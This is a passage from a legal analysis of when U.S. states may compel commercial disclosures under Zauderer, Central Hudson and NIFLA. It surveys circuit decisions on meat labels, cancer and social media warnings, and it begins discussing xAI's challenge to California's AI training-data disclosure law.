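The facts of Zauderer partly support xAI's view that the lenient tests do not cover freestanding reports, since Zauderer had chosen to advertise his fees and Ohio only required him to complete what he said about them. But the rest of Justice White's reasoning applies to reports as much as to advertisements, because accurate facts about a product are useful to the public wherever they appear.

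### Whether *Zauderer* covers only deception

Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three views of how the tests relate. Some courts apply *Zauderer* to required commercial disclosures and *Central Hudson* to restrictions on commercial speech. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, so a state whose disclosure rule fails *Zauderer* can still try to satisfy the stricter *Central Hudson* test. A minority of judges would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech, which would exclude most safety laws.

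The minority can point to the holding, in which White mentioned only the interest in preventing deception. It can also cite *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the main case in which the Supreme Court has since upheld a disclosure under *Zauderer*. Congress had required firms that help people with their debts to state in advertisements that they are debt relief agencies and help people file for bankruptcy. A Minnesota law firm objected that nobody had shown its own advertisements to be misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Congress had evidence of a pattern of advertisements that promised relief from debt without mentioning bankruptcy. She counted the rule's focus on misleading advertisements among the essential features it shared with Ohio's rule.

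*United Foods* (2001) also supports the minority's position. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a fee that mushroom growers had to pay for generic advertising, partly because the fee was not needed to prevent advertisements from misleading consumers. But the case concerned paying for other people's speech, not disclosing facts.

None of these decisions held that preventing deception is the only state interest that qualifies under *Zauderer*. White's reasoning better supports the broader reading, since a company's interest in withholding a fact about its product is no stronger when the state's purpose is to protect health rather than prevent deception. Powell's suggestion in *Central Hudson* also fits that reading. But at least one justice, Clarence Thomas, would go in the opposite direction. He wrote in *Milavetz* that he doubted disclosure requirements burden speech less than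 bans do, and in *Moody* he called for the Court to reconsider *Zauderer*.

### Meat labels

The fullest debate took place in the D.C. Circuit. A 2013 Department of Agriculture rule required retailers to label cuts of meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The meat industry sued, and in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014) the full court upheld the rule under *Zauderer*, even though the government had not defended it as a way to prevent deception.

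Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, reasoned that White had referred to deception because Ohio had asserted an interest in preventing it, and that White's explanation did not depend on that interest. The majority overruled the court's earlier decisions limiting *Zauderer* to deception. It did not decide whether a less than substantial interest could suffice, because it found a substantial one in the long history of country-of-origin labels, consumers' demonstrated desire for them, and their possible use during an outbreak of food-borne illness.

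Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but was more careful in identifying the government's interest. He wrote that the government could not simply assert an interest in informing consumers, because every disclosure law would serve that interest. He relied instead on the government's traditional interest in supporting American farmers and manufacturers, which its lawyers had been reluctant to invoke, apparently because they feared complications in international trade. He also read *Zauderer* as an application of *Central Hudson* to disclosures, in which the limits on factual content, controversy and burden take the place of the stricter test's fourth question.

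Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented and would have limited *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception. She warned the American ranchers who supported the rule that other groups would use the majority's reasoning against them, and that producers might have to disclose what their cattle ate, the environmental effects of beef or their workers' wages. Her warning has some force, because the majority did not explain how much consumer interest is enough to justify a requirement. But courts can strike down many such requirements on other grounds. A wage disclosure, for instance, might fail because wages are not obviously information about the product.

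### Conflict minerals

A year later, a panel of the same court limited *Zauderer* in a different way. To reduce the income that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo earned from mining, Congress had directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies trace the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. Some companies then had to state, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'"

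In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the panel held by two votes to one that the required statement violated the First Amendment. Judge Raymond Randolph had three reasons for the majority:

- *Zauderer* applies to advertising and to labels at the point of sale, and the SEC reports were neither.
- Even if *Zauderer* did apply, the government had not shown that the disclosure would help. Its theory was that publicity would reduce the armed groups' revenue and that the loss of revenue would ease the humanitarian crisis. Randolph thought this was speculation, and he cited signs that the law had made matters worse for people in the region.
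- The phrase "conflict free" was not uncontroversial fact, because it made companies convey that they bore moral responsibility for the war.

Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He saw no reason why a statement that would qualify for lenient review on a product's packaging should face a stricter test in a securities filing, where it interferes less with the company's own message to customers. The statute also defined the phrase, and companies could explain it in their reports.

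Srinivasan had the better argument on location, and it resembles Koh's point in *Stolfi* about price increases in television advertisements and annual filings. But Randolph's rule would be very useful to an AI developer, because a safety framework on a company's website is not a label and is not ordinarily an advertisement. His demand for evidence may be even more useful. Supporters of AI safety laws also expect publicity to change companies' conduct and the changed conduct to prevent harm, and they would have to prove both steps if a court followed Randolph.

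### The law in each circuit

None of the circuits where a developer would probably challenge these state laws has confined *Zauderer* to disclosure rules that prevent deception. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, extended it in 2001 to Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury and in 2009 to New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The court's main limit on the test is that the information must concern the company's own goods or services.

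In *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026), the Second Circuit applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* to a city law that required food delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names, phone numbers, email addresses, delivery addresses and order contents. The court chose that test because the information was about customers and not simply about the apps' services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026). The law failed because the city presumed that customers consented and made them opt out again with every order, when it could have asked them to opt in.

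Later in August, a federal judge in New York dismissed X Corp.'s challenge to the Stop Hiding Hate Act, the state's content-moderation disclosure law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (2026). Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that the judge found no First Amendment violation. The Ninth Circuit had blocked much of a similar California law two years earlier, so the outcome of an AI developer's challenge may also depend heavily on which court hears it.

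The Ninth Circuit has read *Zauderer* broadly when it has decided which test applies. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about phone radiation, it held that the government's interest could be public health and need only be "more than trivial." The full court also applied *Zauderer* that year in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco*, although it blocked the city's warning on soda advertisements as too burdensome. But the panel in *Stolfi* avoided choosing between the tests, and a district judge applied *Central Hudson* to California's AI training-data law.

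The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, does not appear to have decided which government interests can justify requiring a factual disclosure. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), it considered an Illinois law that required a large "18" sticker on video games the state considered sexually explicit. The court applied strict scrutiny because the sticker expressed a contested opinion, so it did not need to decide which interests would support a factual disclosure.

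The Fifth Circuit, which often rules for businesses that sue regulators, has also applied *Zauderer* broadly. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), it rejected a First Amendment challenge to a rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their shares, though it found other legal faults in the rule. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), it upheld graphic health warnings on cigarettes. The share-buyback decision is hard to reconcile with Randolph's view that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels, and it helps a state that wants to require companies to explain their reasons.

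| Circuit | AI safety law | Does *Zauderer* reach beyond deception? | Main limit or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | New York RAISE Act | Yes | Information must concern the company's own goods or services (*DoorDash*) |
| Seventh | Illinois SB 315 | Apparently undecided | Strict scrutiny for a label that expressed an opinion (*Blagojevich*) |
| Ninth | California SB 53 | Yes (*CTIA*) | Recent judges have avoided *Zauderer* or chosen *Central Hudson* |
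| Fifth | None | Yes (*R.J. Reynolds*) | Applied to securities filings as well as labels |
| D.C. | None | Yes (*American Meat Institute*) | Only advertising and point-of-sale labels (*National Association of Manufacturers*) |

### *National Retail Federation v. James*: notices about algorithmic prices

A recent New York case shows how much easier it can be for a state to defend a disclosure law under *Zauderer*. Under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set the price it shows that customer must state next to the price, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A business faces a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, but the attorney general must first give it a chance to correct the violation.

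The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the law took effect. It feared that shoppers would think a store had exploited their health or income data or raised the price, when the store might only be giving a loyalty program member a discount. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025 without any fact-finding. His opinion appears in the appendix to the National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026).

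The retailers argued that *Zauderer* did not apply because New York was not correcting deceptive advertising. Rakoff answered that the Second Circuit had long applied the test to laws that simply gave consumers better information, including the law on mercury labels. The retailers also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave closer scrutiny to a Vermont law that restricted certain companies' use of data about doctors' prescriptions. They noted that New York's law exempted insurers and some other businesses. Rakoff thought *Sorrell* concerned laws that prevent people from speaking, and requiring a notice does not prevent anyone from speaking. In a footnote, he left open whether a disclosure law could burden one group or viewpoint so heavily that *Sorrell* would apply.

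Rakoff then found the notice factual, since a retailer had to post it only when it was true. He accepted for argument's sake that people might disagree about algorithmic pricing, but reasoned that a retailer's use of it would still be a fact and that the retailer could add a defense of the practice. He also cited Second Circuit precedent that a state need not offer "evidence or empirical data" to justify a commercial disclosure. New York therefore had more support than it needed in the Federal Trade Commission's early research on such pricing, which the retailers dismissed as preliminary.

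The same court applied closer review to a law that restricts speech about prices. In September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni suspended a New York provision that barred landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from certain software. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, in what she called a "close call."

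The retailers have appealed to the Second Circuit. The federation argues that Rakoff chose the test too early, that the notice does not correct any deception, and that he decided how shoppers would understand it without letting the retailers produce consumer surveys. The last argument is the most promising, because whether a notice misleads people is partly a question of fact. The argument about deception contradicts 25 years of Second Circuit precedent. New York responded in February with the Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending on its *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) page.

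New York would cite Rakoff's opinion in defense of the RAISE Act, but the two cases are only partly comparable. He was reviewing a requirement to display one sentence about a price beside that price, while the RAISE Act requires a developer to write a long safety framework.

### Which interests are substantial

Courts have accepted many interests as substantial besides energy conservation and fair rates, including public health, protection from toxic materials, and clear price information. Laws fail at this step less often, but in *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court held that Ohio's concern for the dignity of the legal profession could not justify its ban on illustrations.

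Protecting one industry from another is a more doubtful government interest. New York City defended its customer-data law as a way to help restaurants against delivery apps. The majority in *DoorDash* (2026) did not need to reject that interest, but Park objected in his concurrence that the city was compelling speech "for nothing more than economic favoritism." Kavanaugh's reliance on support for American farmers is hard to reconcile with that objection.

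The leading case on consumer curiosity is *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state did not claim that the milk was unsafe, and the Food and Drug Administration had found no significant difference between it and other milk. Vermont relied on its residents' strong interest and their "right to know." The Second Circuit held that this was not enough, because otherwise a state could demand any information that consumers wanted. Judge Pierre Leval dissented, arguing that the majority had misdescribed the law. He saw the law as a response not to idle curiosity but to Vermonters' worries about their health, the cows' health and the survival of small dairy farms.

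White argued in *Zauderer* that a company has little interest in withholding a fact. The burden of disclosing it is therefore small, but the state still needs a reason to impose that burden, so the rule against relying on curiosity can be consistent with *Zauderer*. The two seem to conflict because, if the Constitution protects commercial speech for the sake of consumers, their wish to know something should arguably count for a good deal.

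Later judges have read *Amestoy* narrowly. In the mercury case, the Second Circuit limited it to laws that serve only consumer curiosity, and the mercury labels served health and the environment. Rakoff distinguished it because the hormone in *Amestoy* made no discernible difference to the milk, while a pricing algorithm determines what the customer pays. Under these decisions, a state can rely on consumers' desire for information if it can also say what the information will help them do or avoid.

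A state defending an AI safety law has much more than public curiosity to justify it, but it must choose how to describe its interest. If the state says it wants to inform the public, publication achieves that goal almost automatically, as Williams recognized in the meat-label case, but Kavanaugh's objection applies. If it says it wants to prevent catastrophes, a judge who follows Randolph will ask for proof that publishing a document makes a catastrophe less likely. The state could instead claim the more modest purpose of helping customers, investors and outside researchers judge how a developer handles dangerous capabilities. That purpose gives the public a use for the information and does not require the state to prove that a particular disaster would otherwise happen.

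## Testing whether a disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome

Even when a court applies *Zauderer*, a company can object that a required statement fails the test because it is not purely factual, is controversial, or is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Companies have had more success with such objections since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on abortion notices, *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra*.

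### Purely factual statements

In *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a ruling on social media warnings, Judge William Martínez of the US District Court for the District of Colorado quoted the Ninth Circuit's definition of a purely factual disclosure as one that requires only "accurate, factual information." This definition is nearly circular. It works for a price or a release date, but helps little when a company must exercise judgment before it can make the statement.

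A Texas law required booksellers to rate the books they sold to public schools for sexual content. The state compared the ratings to nutrition labels. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because booksellers had to weigh many factors, including community standards, to reach a rating. Two careful booksellers could disagree about the same novel in a way that two careful laboratories measuring the sugar in a cereal should not.

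A picture can be accurate and still work mainly by frightening people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to require graphic cigarette warnings in 2011, with images that included a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat. The D.C. Circuit struck them down in 2012, reasoning that the images were meant to provoke emotion rather than inform. The FDA replaced them in 2020 with 11 warnings that each paired a sentence about a disease with a realistic illustration of it, such as one of a woman with a tumor on her neck.

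The Fifth Circuit upheld the new set in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024). It reasoned that a fact does not stop being a fact because it upsets people, and that the consequences of smoking are upsetting. That seems right, though the two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look, since each of the new illustrations depicted the medical condition named beside it and several of the old images did not. (In January 2025 a Texas trial judge put the rule on hold again for a reason unrelated to speech. He thought the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by requiring more warnings than Congress had listed.)

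### *NIFLA* and the meaning of "uncontroversial"

*NIFLA* concerned crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. A 2015 California law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion to eligible women, with a telephone number. The notice was accurate and did not recommend any of the services.

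The Supreme Court ruled for the centers, 5–4. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because it concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." Sokhansanj and Arnold write that the decision gave new weight to a requirement that courts had not emphasized before. It also left lower courts to work out what has to be uncontroversial.

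Read literally, Thomas's sentence makes the *topic* decisive, so a company could defeat a requirement to disclose accurate information by showing that people argue about the subject. This reading would be very useful to an AI developer, because experts and politicians disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent offered the main alternative, which is to consider only whether the statement itself is controversial. He agreed that abortion is controversial but pointed out that nobody disputed that the state's services were available. On this view, a developer could not object to stating which tests it ran merely because people disagree about the danger the tests measure.

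Neither reading is satisfactory by itself. Most subjects that legislatures regulate are controversial, including wages, guns, energy and food, so under the topic reading *Zauderer* would rarely apply. Thomas evidently did not intend that, because he added that the Court was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. But the statement reading gives little protection against a state that takes sides by choosing which true facts a speaker must recite.

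The Ninth Circuit took a middle position in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). It declined to treat a factual statement as controversial merely because someone could connect it to a controversial issue. The court explained that the notice in *NIFLA* was different because it forced the centers to take sides in a heated political controversy and deliver a message at odds with their mission. This explanation fits the facts of *NIFLA* well, although Thomas did not state the rule that way.

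The Second Circuit also declined to treat a disclosure as controversial just because its topic is. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), anti-abortion organizations challenged a New York law that required employee handbooks to mention the state's ban on discrimination over reproductive health decisions. The court reasoned that a notice of a legal right can be uncontroversial even if the policy behind the right is not. A federal judge in New York reviewing the RAISE Act would have to follow that decision, so the broad debate about AI is less of a problem for the state.

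Under the Fifth Circuit's definition in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), which Martínez quoted, a statement is uncontroversial if there is no good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute about its truth and it is not "an integral part of a live, contentious political or moral debate." A statement could therefore touch on a political debate and still be uncontroversial, provided it is not an integral part of that debate.

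### How the scientific evidence decided the warning cases

The *Berkeley* case began with a city ordinance that made phone retailers tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. Federal rules let manufacturers test a phone held slightly away from the body, so a phone worn against the skin can exceed the limit, and regulators already required manuals to mention the recommended distance. Berkeley therefore did not need to prove that phones injure anyone, and it did not do so.

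CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, replied that the limit includes a large safety margin, so a customer who exceeded it would not be in danger. Judge Michelle Friedland accepted much of this argument in her dissent. She thought an ordinary reader would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which the city had not shown. The majority looked at the notice sentence by sentence and found each sentence true. (The notice did not last. In 2020 a trial judge held that federal phone regulations preempted the ordinance.)

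The cigarette warnings made a much stronger claim, that smoking *causes* particular diseases, but the FDA had decades of research to support it. The manufacturers attacked the images more than the science. A court can therefore treat a statement about causation as uncontroversial even when a large industry objects to making it.

California lost in court when it required cancer warnings based on weaker evidence. Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer." California may list a chemical based on animal studies alone. Acrylamide, one such chemical, forms when people bake, fry or roast starchy foods, and is present in bread, French fries and coffee. High doses cause tumors in laboratory animals, but studies of people's diets have not found a consistent link to cancer.

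In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning. The court reasoned that reputable scientists disagreed about the risk to humans, and that shoppers, unaware of the special legal meaning of "known", would think the state knew that the food could give them cancer. A district judge made the injunction permanent in May 2025.

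Official bodies were more evenly divided on whether glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, causes cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, based on sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in several other countries considered it unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The EPA's position was weakened in 2022, when the Ninth Circuit threw out the agency's health analysis for failing to follow its own guidelines.

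California tried to save its cancer warning for glyphosate by rewriting it. The last version attributed the cancer finding to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, reported the EPA's contrary view and added that risk depends on exposure. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit still blocked it, 2–1. The majority thought the warning as a whole conveyed that glyphosate is unsafe, a conclusion that most regulators rejected. The warning also failed intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, partly because California could have published its view of glyphosate itself.

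The Berkeley and glyphosate decisions are hard to reconcile. Every sentence in both notices was literally true, but both notices arguably gave readers an impression of danger that the government had not proved. The court relied on the individual sentences in the Berkeley case and on the overall impression in the glyphosate case. The best distinction is the federal regulator's position, since Berkeley repeated advice already in phone manuals, whereas California asked farmers and manufacturers to promote a conclusion that the EPA rejected. Sokhansanj and Arnold read the chemical cases as extending *NIFLA* from political controversies to scientific ones.

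That extension could reward a company for manufacturing doubt. Courts require the dispute to be in good faith, but at the preliminary injunction stage a judge will have only a few weeks and a large number of expert declarations to work from in identifying bad-faith science.

| Required warning | Evidence behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use may exceed federal radiation guidelines | Federal limits and testing rules supported the statement; no proof of injury | Upheld, later preempted |
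| Smoking causes named diseases | Decades of research | Upheld, later suspended on other grounds |
| Acrylamide in food is known to cause cancer | Tumors in animals; no consistent link in human studies | Blocked |
| Glyphosate is a probable carcinogen, with the EPA's contrary view | One international agency against the EPA and other regulators | Blocked |

### Mental-health warnings on social media

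States have since begun to require warnings about social media, where the science is at least as contested. Colorado's 2024 law, House Bill 24-1136, required large platforms to give users under 18 information about the effects of social media on their health and developing brains. Peer-reviewed research or a state resource bank had to support the information. A platform could design its own way of providing it or use a pop-up that appeared when a user had spent an hour on the platform in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then repeated at least every 30 minutes.

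NetChoice sued, and Martínez suspended the requirement on November 6, 2025. He held that the warnings were not commercial speech, because they made companies "opine" on a matter of social and scientific concern. He also held that they probably failed strict scrutiny, because Colorado could have educated minors itself, as the same law already arranged for it to do. He therefore did not decide whether the warnings were factual or uncontroversial.

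Colorado argued that the law was flexible because companies could write their own text. Martínez answered that every company would still have to convey the state's belief that heavy use may be risky. That answer is open to doubt, because the law called for research-based information that helps minors understand the effects of social media, and a platform could arguably have complied by summarizing studies that found small or mixed effects.

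The parties did argue about the evidence. MediaPost's *Court Blocks Colorado Law Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* reports that NetChoice claimed there was an "intense scholarly and social debate" about teenagers and social media. It also quotes a 2023 report that both sides could cite, in which then-Surgeon General Vivek Murthy wrote that social media may benefit some young people but could pose "a profound risk of harm" to their mental health.

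On appeal, Colorado described the warnings as "factual, research-based information" about the companies' own products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). Emphasizing the companies' own products would have helped Colorado distinguish *NIFLA*. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado. MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital-rights groups opposed Colorado and called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial."

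Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law. The Tenth Circuit therefore will not settle the question in this case, and the injunction stays in place. Judges in other states do not have to follow it.

California's version, Assembly Bill 56, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (National Law Review, *Warning! States Continue to Worry About Social Media and Teens*, 2025). Platforms must show young users a message that acknowledges possible benefits of social media but says the surgeon general has warned of an association with significant mental health harms. NetChoice challenged the law in October (Bilyk, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, 2026). Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the challenge.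 In *The Right Not to Speak* (2026), he argues that the messages are subjective government viewpoints and that defending them in court will waste taxpayers' money.

California can answer that the surgeon general did give this warning and that "association" is a weaker claim than "cause." But its last glyphosate warning included a similar attribution, which did not persuade the Ninth Circuit. California's better argument is that no federal agency has taken the opposite position about social media, as the EPA did about glyphosate. It must first persuade the court that the message is commercial speech, and the circuit's 2024 decision on reports about risks to children makes that difficult.

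On November 13, Foster (2026) announced NetChoice's suit against a similar New York law, Senate Bill S4505, in *NetChoice Sues New York*. The group relies on the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the California or New York law.

MPR News (2026) reported that Minnesota's warning requirement was due to begin on July 1, 2026, but that the attorney general was not yet enforcing it that day because of another NetChoice suit. In the *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), the state compares social media companies to cigarette makers that promised their products were safe when they knew otherwise. The comparison may help show why a warning is needed, but it does not show that the science on social media is as settled as the science on smoking. Under *Zauderer*,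 the state must show both.

### When a burden is too heavy

The last condition has two parts, and California failed both in *NIFLA*. Another provision of its law required pregnancy centers without a medical license to say on site and in their advertising that they were unlicensed and had no licensed medical provider. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this notice was uncontroversial, because the requirement failed the last condition anyway.

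The notice was *unjustified* because California had no evidence that women mistook the centers for medical clinics. The Court required the state to prove a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical." In *Zauderer*, the Court had accepted the risk of confusion about legal fees without a survey, so a state may still rely on common sense when the problem is obvious, but relying on common sense alone would be unwise for a new technology.

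The notice was also *unduly burdensome*. Thomas gave the example of a center with a billboard reading "Choose Life." The center would have had to add a 29-word government statement, in as many as 13 languages, which would have drowned out its two-word message. The Court had raised a similar objection in *Ibanez v. Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation* (1994), where the state wanted a disclaimer too detailed to fit on a business card.

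San Francisco lost for a similar reason in *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019). Its ordinance required advertisements for sugary drinks to carry a warning that such drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay, in a box covering at least 20 percent of the advertisement. All eleven Ninth Circuit judges who heard the case agreed that the companies should get an injunction, but they disagreed about why. The majority found that the city had not justified the warning's size, because the city's own evidence indicated that a warning half as large would have worked. The majority did not hold that a 10 percent warning would be lawful.

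The Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's cigarette rule, which required warnings to cover 20 percent of each advertisement and the top half of the front and back of every pack. There is evidently no fixed limit on a warning's size. A state can justify a larger warning if the danger is greater and smaller warnings have failed, as the FDA argued the text-only cigarette warnings had, having hardly changed since 1984.

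The new social media laws could be found too burdensome even if their warnings are accurate. After a user spends three hours on a platform in a day, California requires an unskippable warning that covers at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds. San Francisco's warning box, by comparison, took up one-fifth of an advertisement. According to NetChoice, Minnesota requires adults as well as minors to affirm that they understand the warning before they can use a platform.

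A report on a company's website does not crowd out any other message, so the laws that Texas and Florida passed in 2021 are closer precedents than rules for billboards and screens. Those laws required large social media platforms to explain their decisions to remove users' posts. The explanations did not take space from anyone's speech, but platforms would have had to write a great many of them. YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in a three-month period.

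In *NetChoice v. Attorney General* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit blocked a Florida rule that required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post. A platform had seven days to send a "thorough rationale" for the removal and an account of how it had found the post, and it risked damages of up to $100,000 for each violation. The court thought platforms would respond by removing fewer posts, which would discourage their own protected speech. It did not block Florida's other disclosure rules, including those that required platforms to publish their moderation standards and notify users of changes to them.

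Four months later, in *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas requirement. The rulings differed partly because Texas required less detail, but the courts also disagreed about what counts as a burden. The Fifth Circuit thought the platforms had shown only that explanations would take effort and money, and it held that the relevant burden under *Zauderer* is a burden on speech. The platforms were also already notifying users of many removals.

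The Supreme Court vacated both rulings in *Moody* and told the lower courts to consider whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. It cited *Zauderer* but did not say how to decide whether a burden is undue. Florida's law was heading for trial in June 2026, even though the judge considered it "literally impossible" to obey, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026).

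The Fifth Circuit was right that expense alone should not be enough to make a disclosure requirement too burdensome, because every reporting law costs money. But it separated cost from speech too sharply. If a company incurs an expense each time it makes a protected decision, the expense can change the decision. Florida's requirement had that effect because a platform could avoid writing an explanation by leaving the post up. A company that owes one report a year must write it whatever it decides, so it cannot avoid the work by saying less.

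### Separating facts from judgments

These cases suggest four kinds of statement, and a single document can contain all of them. The checklist below assumes that the disclosure is commercial speech about the company's own product and that the court has decided to apply the *Zauderer* test.

| Kind of statement | How to recognize it | Example from an AI safety document | Prospects under *Zauderer* |
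|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Someone could check it against a record or measurement | The date of a model's release, or the name of an outside evaluator | Good, unless it misleads by what it omits |
| The company's own policy | The company has already adopted it and can report it without endorsing the state's view | The test result at which the company has decided to add safeguards | Fairly good; worse if the state makes the company take a position on a contested subject |
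| Forecast | It concerns what might happen, and experts with the same evidence could disagree | The likelihood that a model will help someone make a biological weapon | Uncertain; poor if the state dictates the conclusion |
| Value judgment | More evidence would not settle it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Poor |

A legislature can make a disclosure factual by asking a company which tests it ran and what the results were, instead of whether its product is dangerous. Saying whether a product is dangerous requires a forecast, which readers can make themselves from the test results.

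A requirement that a company report its own past forecast is a harder case. "In March, our evaluators concluded that the model gave novices little help" describes something that happened, although other experts might dispute the conclusion. California could not make its glyphosate warning acceptable by attributing the claim to an international agency, but that warning would have required growers to repeat someone else's conclusion that they rejected. A company that reports its own conclusion does not have to endorse anything it disbelieves. This argument is weaker if the company formed an opinion only because the law required one. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit objected both to making businesses form opinions about risks to children and to making them report those opinions.

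## xAI v. Bonta, the first appeal over an AI transparency law

California's training-data law mostly requires developers to disclose facts they could check against their own records, so it should be easier to defend than the state's laws on hate speech and risks to children. xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block it. The case is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift's *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (2026). California has won so far, but the trial judge's reasoning leaves similar laws vulnerable to challenge.

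### What the law requires

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any system that Californians can use. They must post the summary before they release a system or substantially change one, for instance by retraining it. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, but it covers systems released since January 1, 2022.

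The summary must address twelve topics:

| Topic | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names or descriptions |
| How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Explanation |
| Number of data points | Figure, range or estimate |
| Types of data points | Description |
| Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain | Yes or no |
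| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no |
| Whether they include personal information | Yes or no |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Yes or no |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | Yes or no, with an explanation |
| When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues | Dates |
| When the developer first used the datasets | Dates |
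| Whether the system uses synthetic data, which developers generate instead of collecting | Yes or no |

Only two of the listed topics require explanations, and both concern the developer's own purposes. But the list is not exhaustive, and the statute does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. Both gaps became important in the lawsuit.

AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in national airspace, and national-security, military or defense systems available only to a federal entity. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. It therefore covers many more developers than SB 53, and it lacks SB 53's provision for redacting trade secrets.

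AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to do so.

### What xAI had already published

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It had already published technical documents about Grok, its AI model, including a model card dated November 17. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites that card as an example of the high-level information developers publish anyway. xAI's AB 2013 disclosure appears in the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated the day after it sued. According to Popular AI, the disclosure names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

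OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures without suing, as Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) notes. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems by broad source, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

These postings made it harder for xAI to argue that the law would ruin it. Its complaint had called the burden "onerous and economically devastating," yet the company had apparently complied with a few general phrases. Its best reply was that California might later demand more. On March 3, xAI told the court that the state had not properly answered an order about whether it planned to enforce the law, according to Weld's *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026). On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court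 for the Los Angeles area accepted that xAI had standing to sue but refused the injunction.

### Why Bernal found the disclosures commercial

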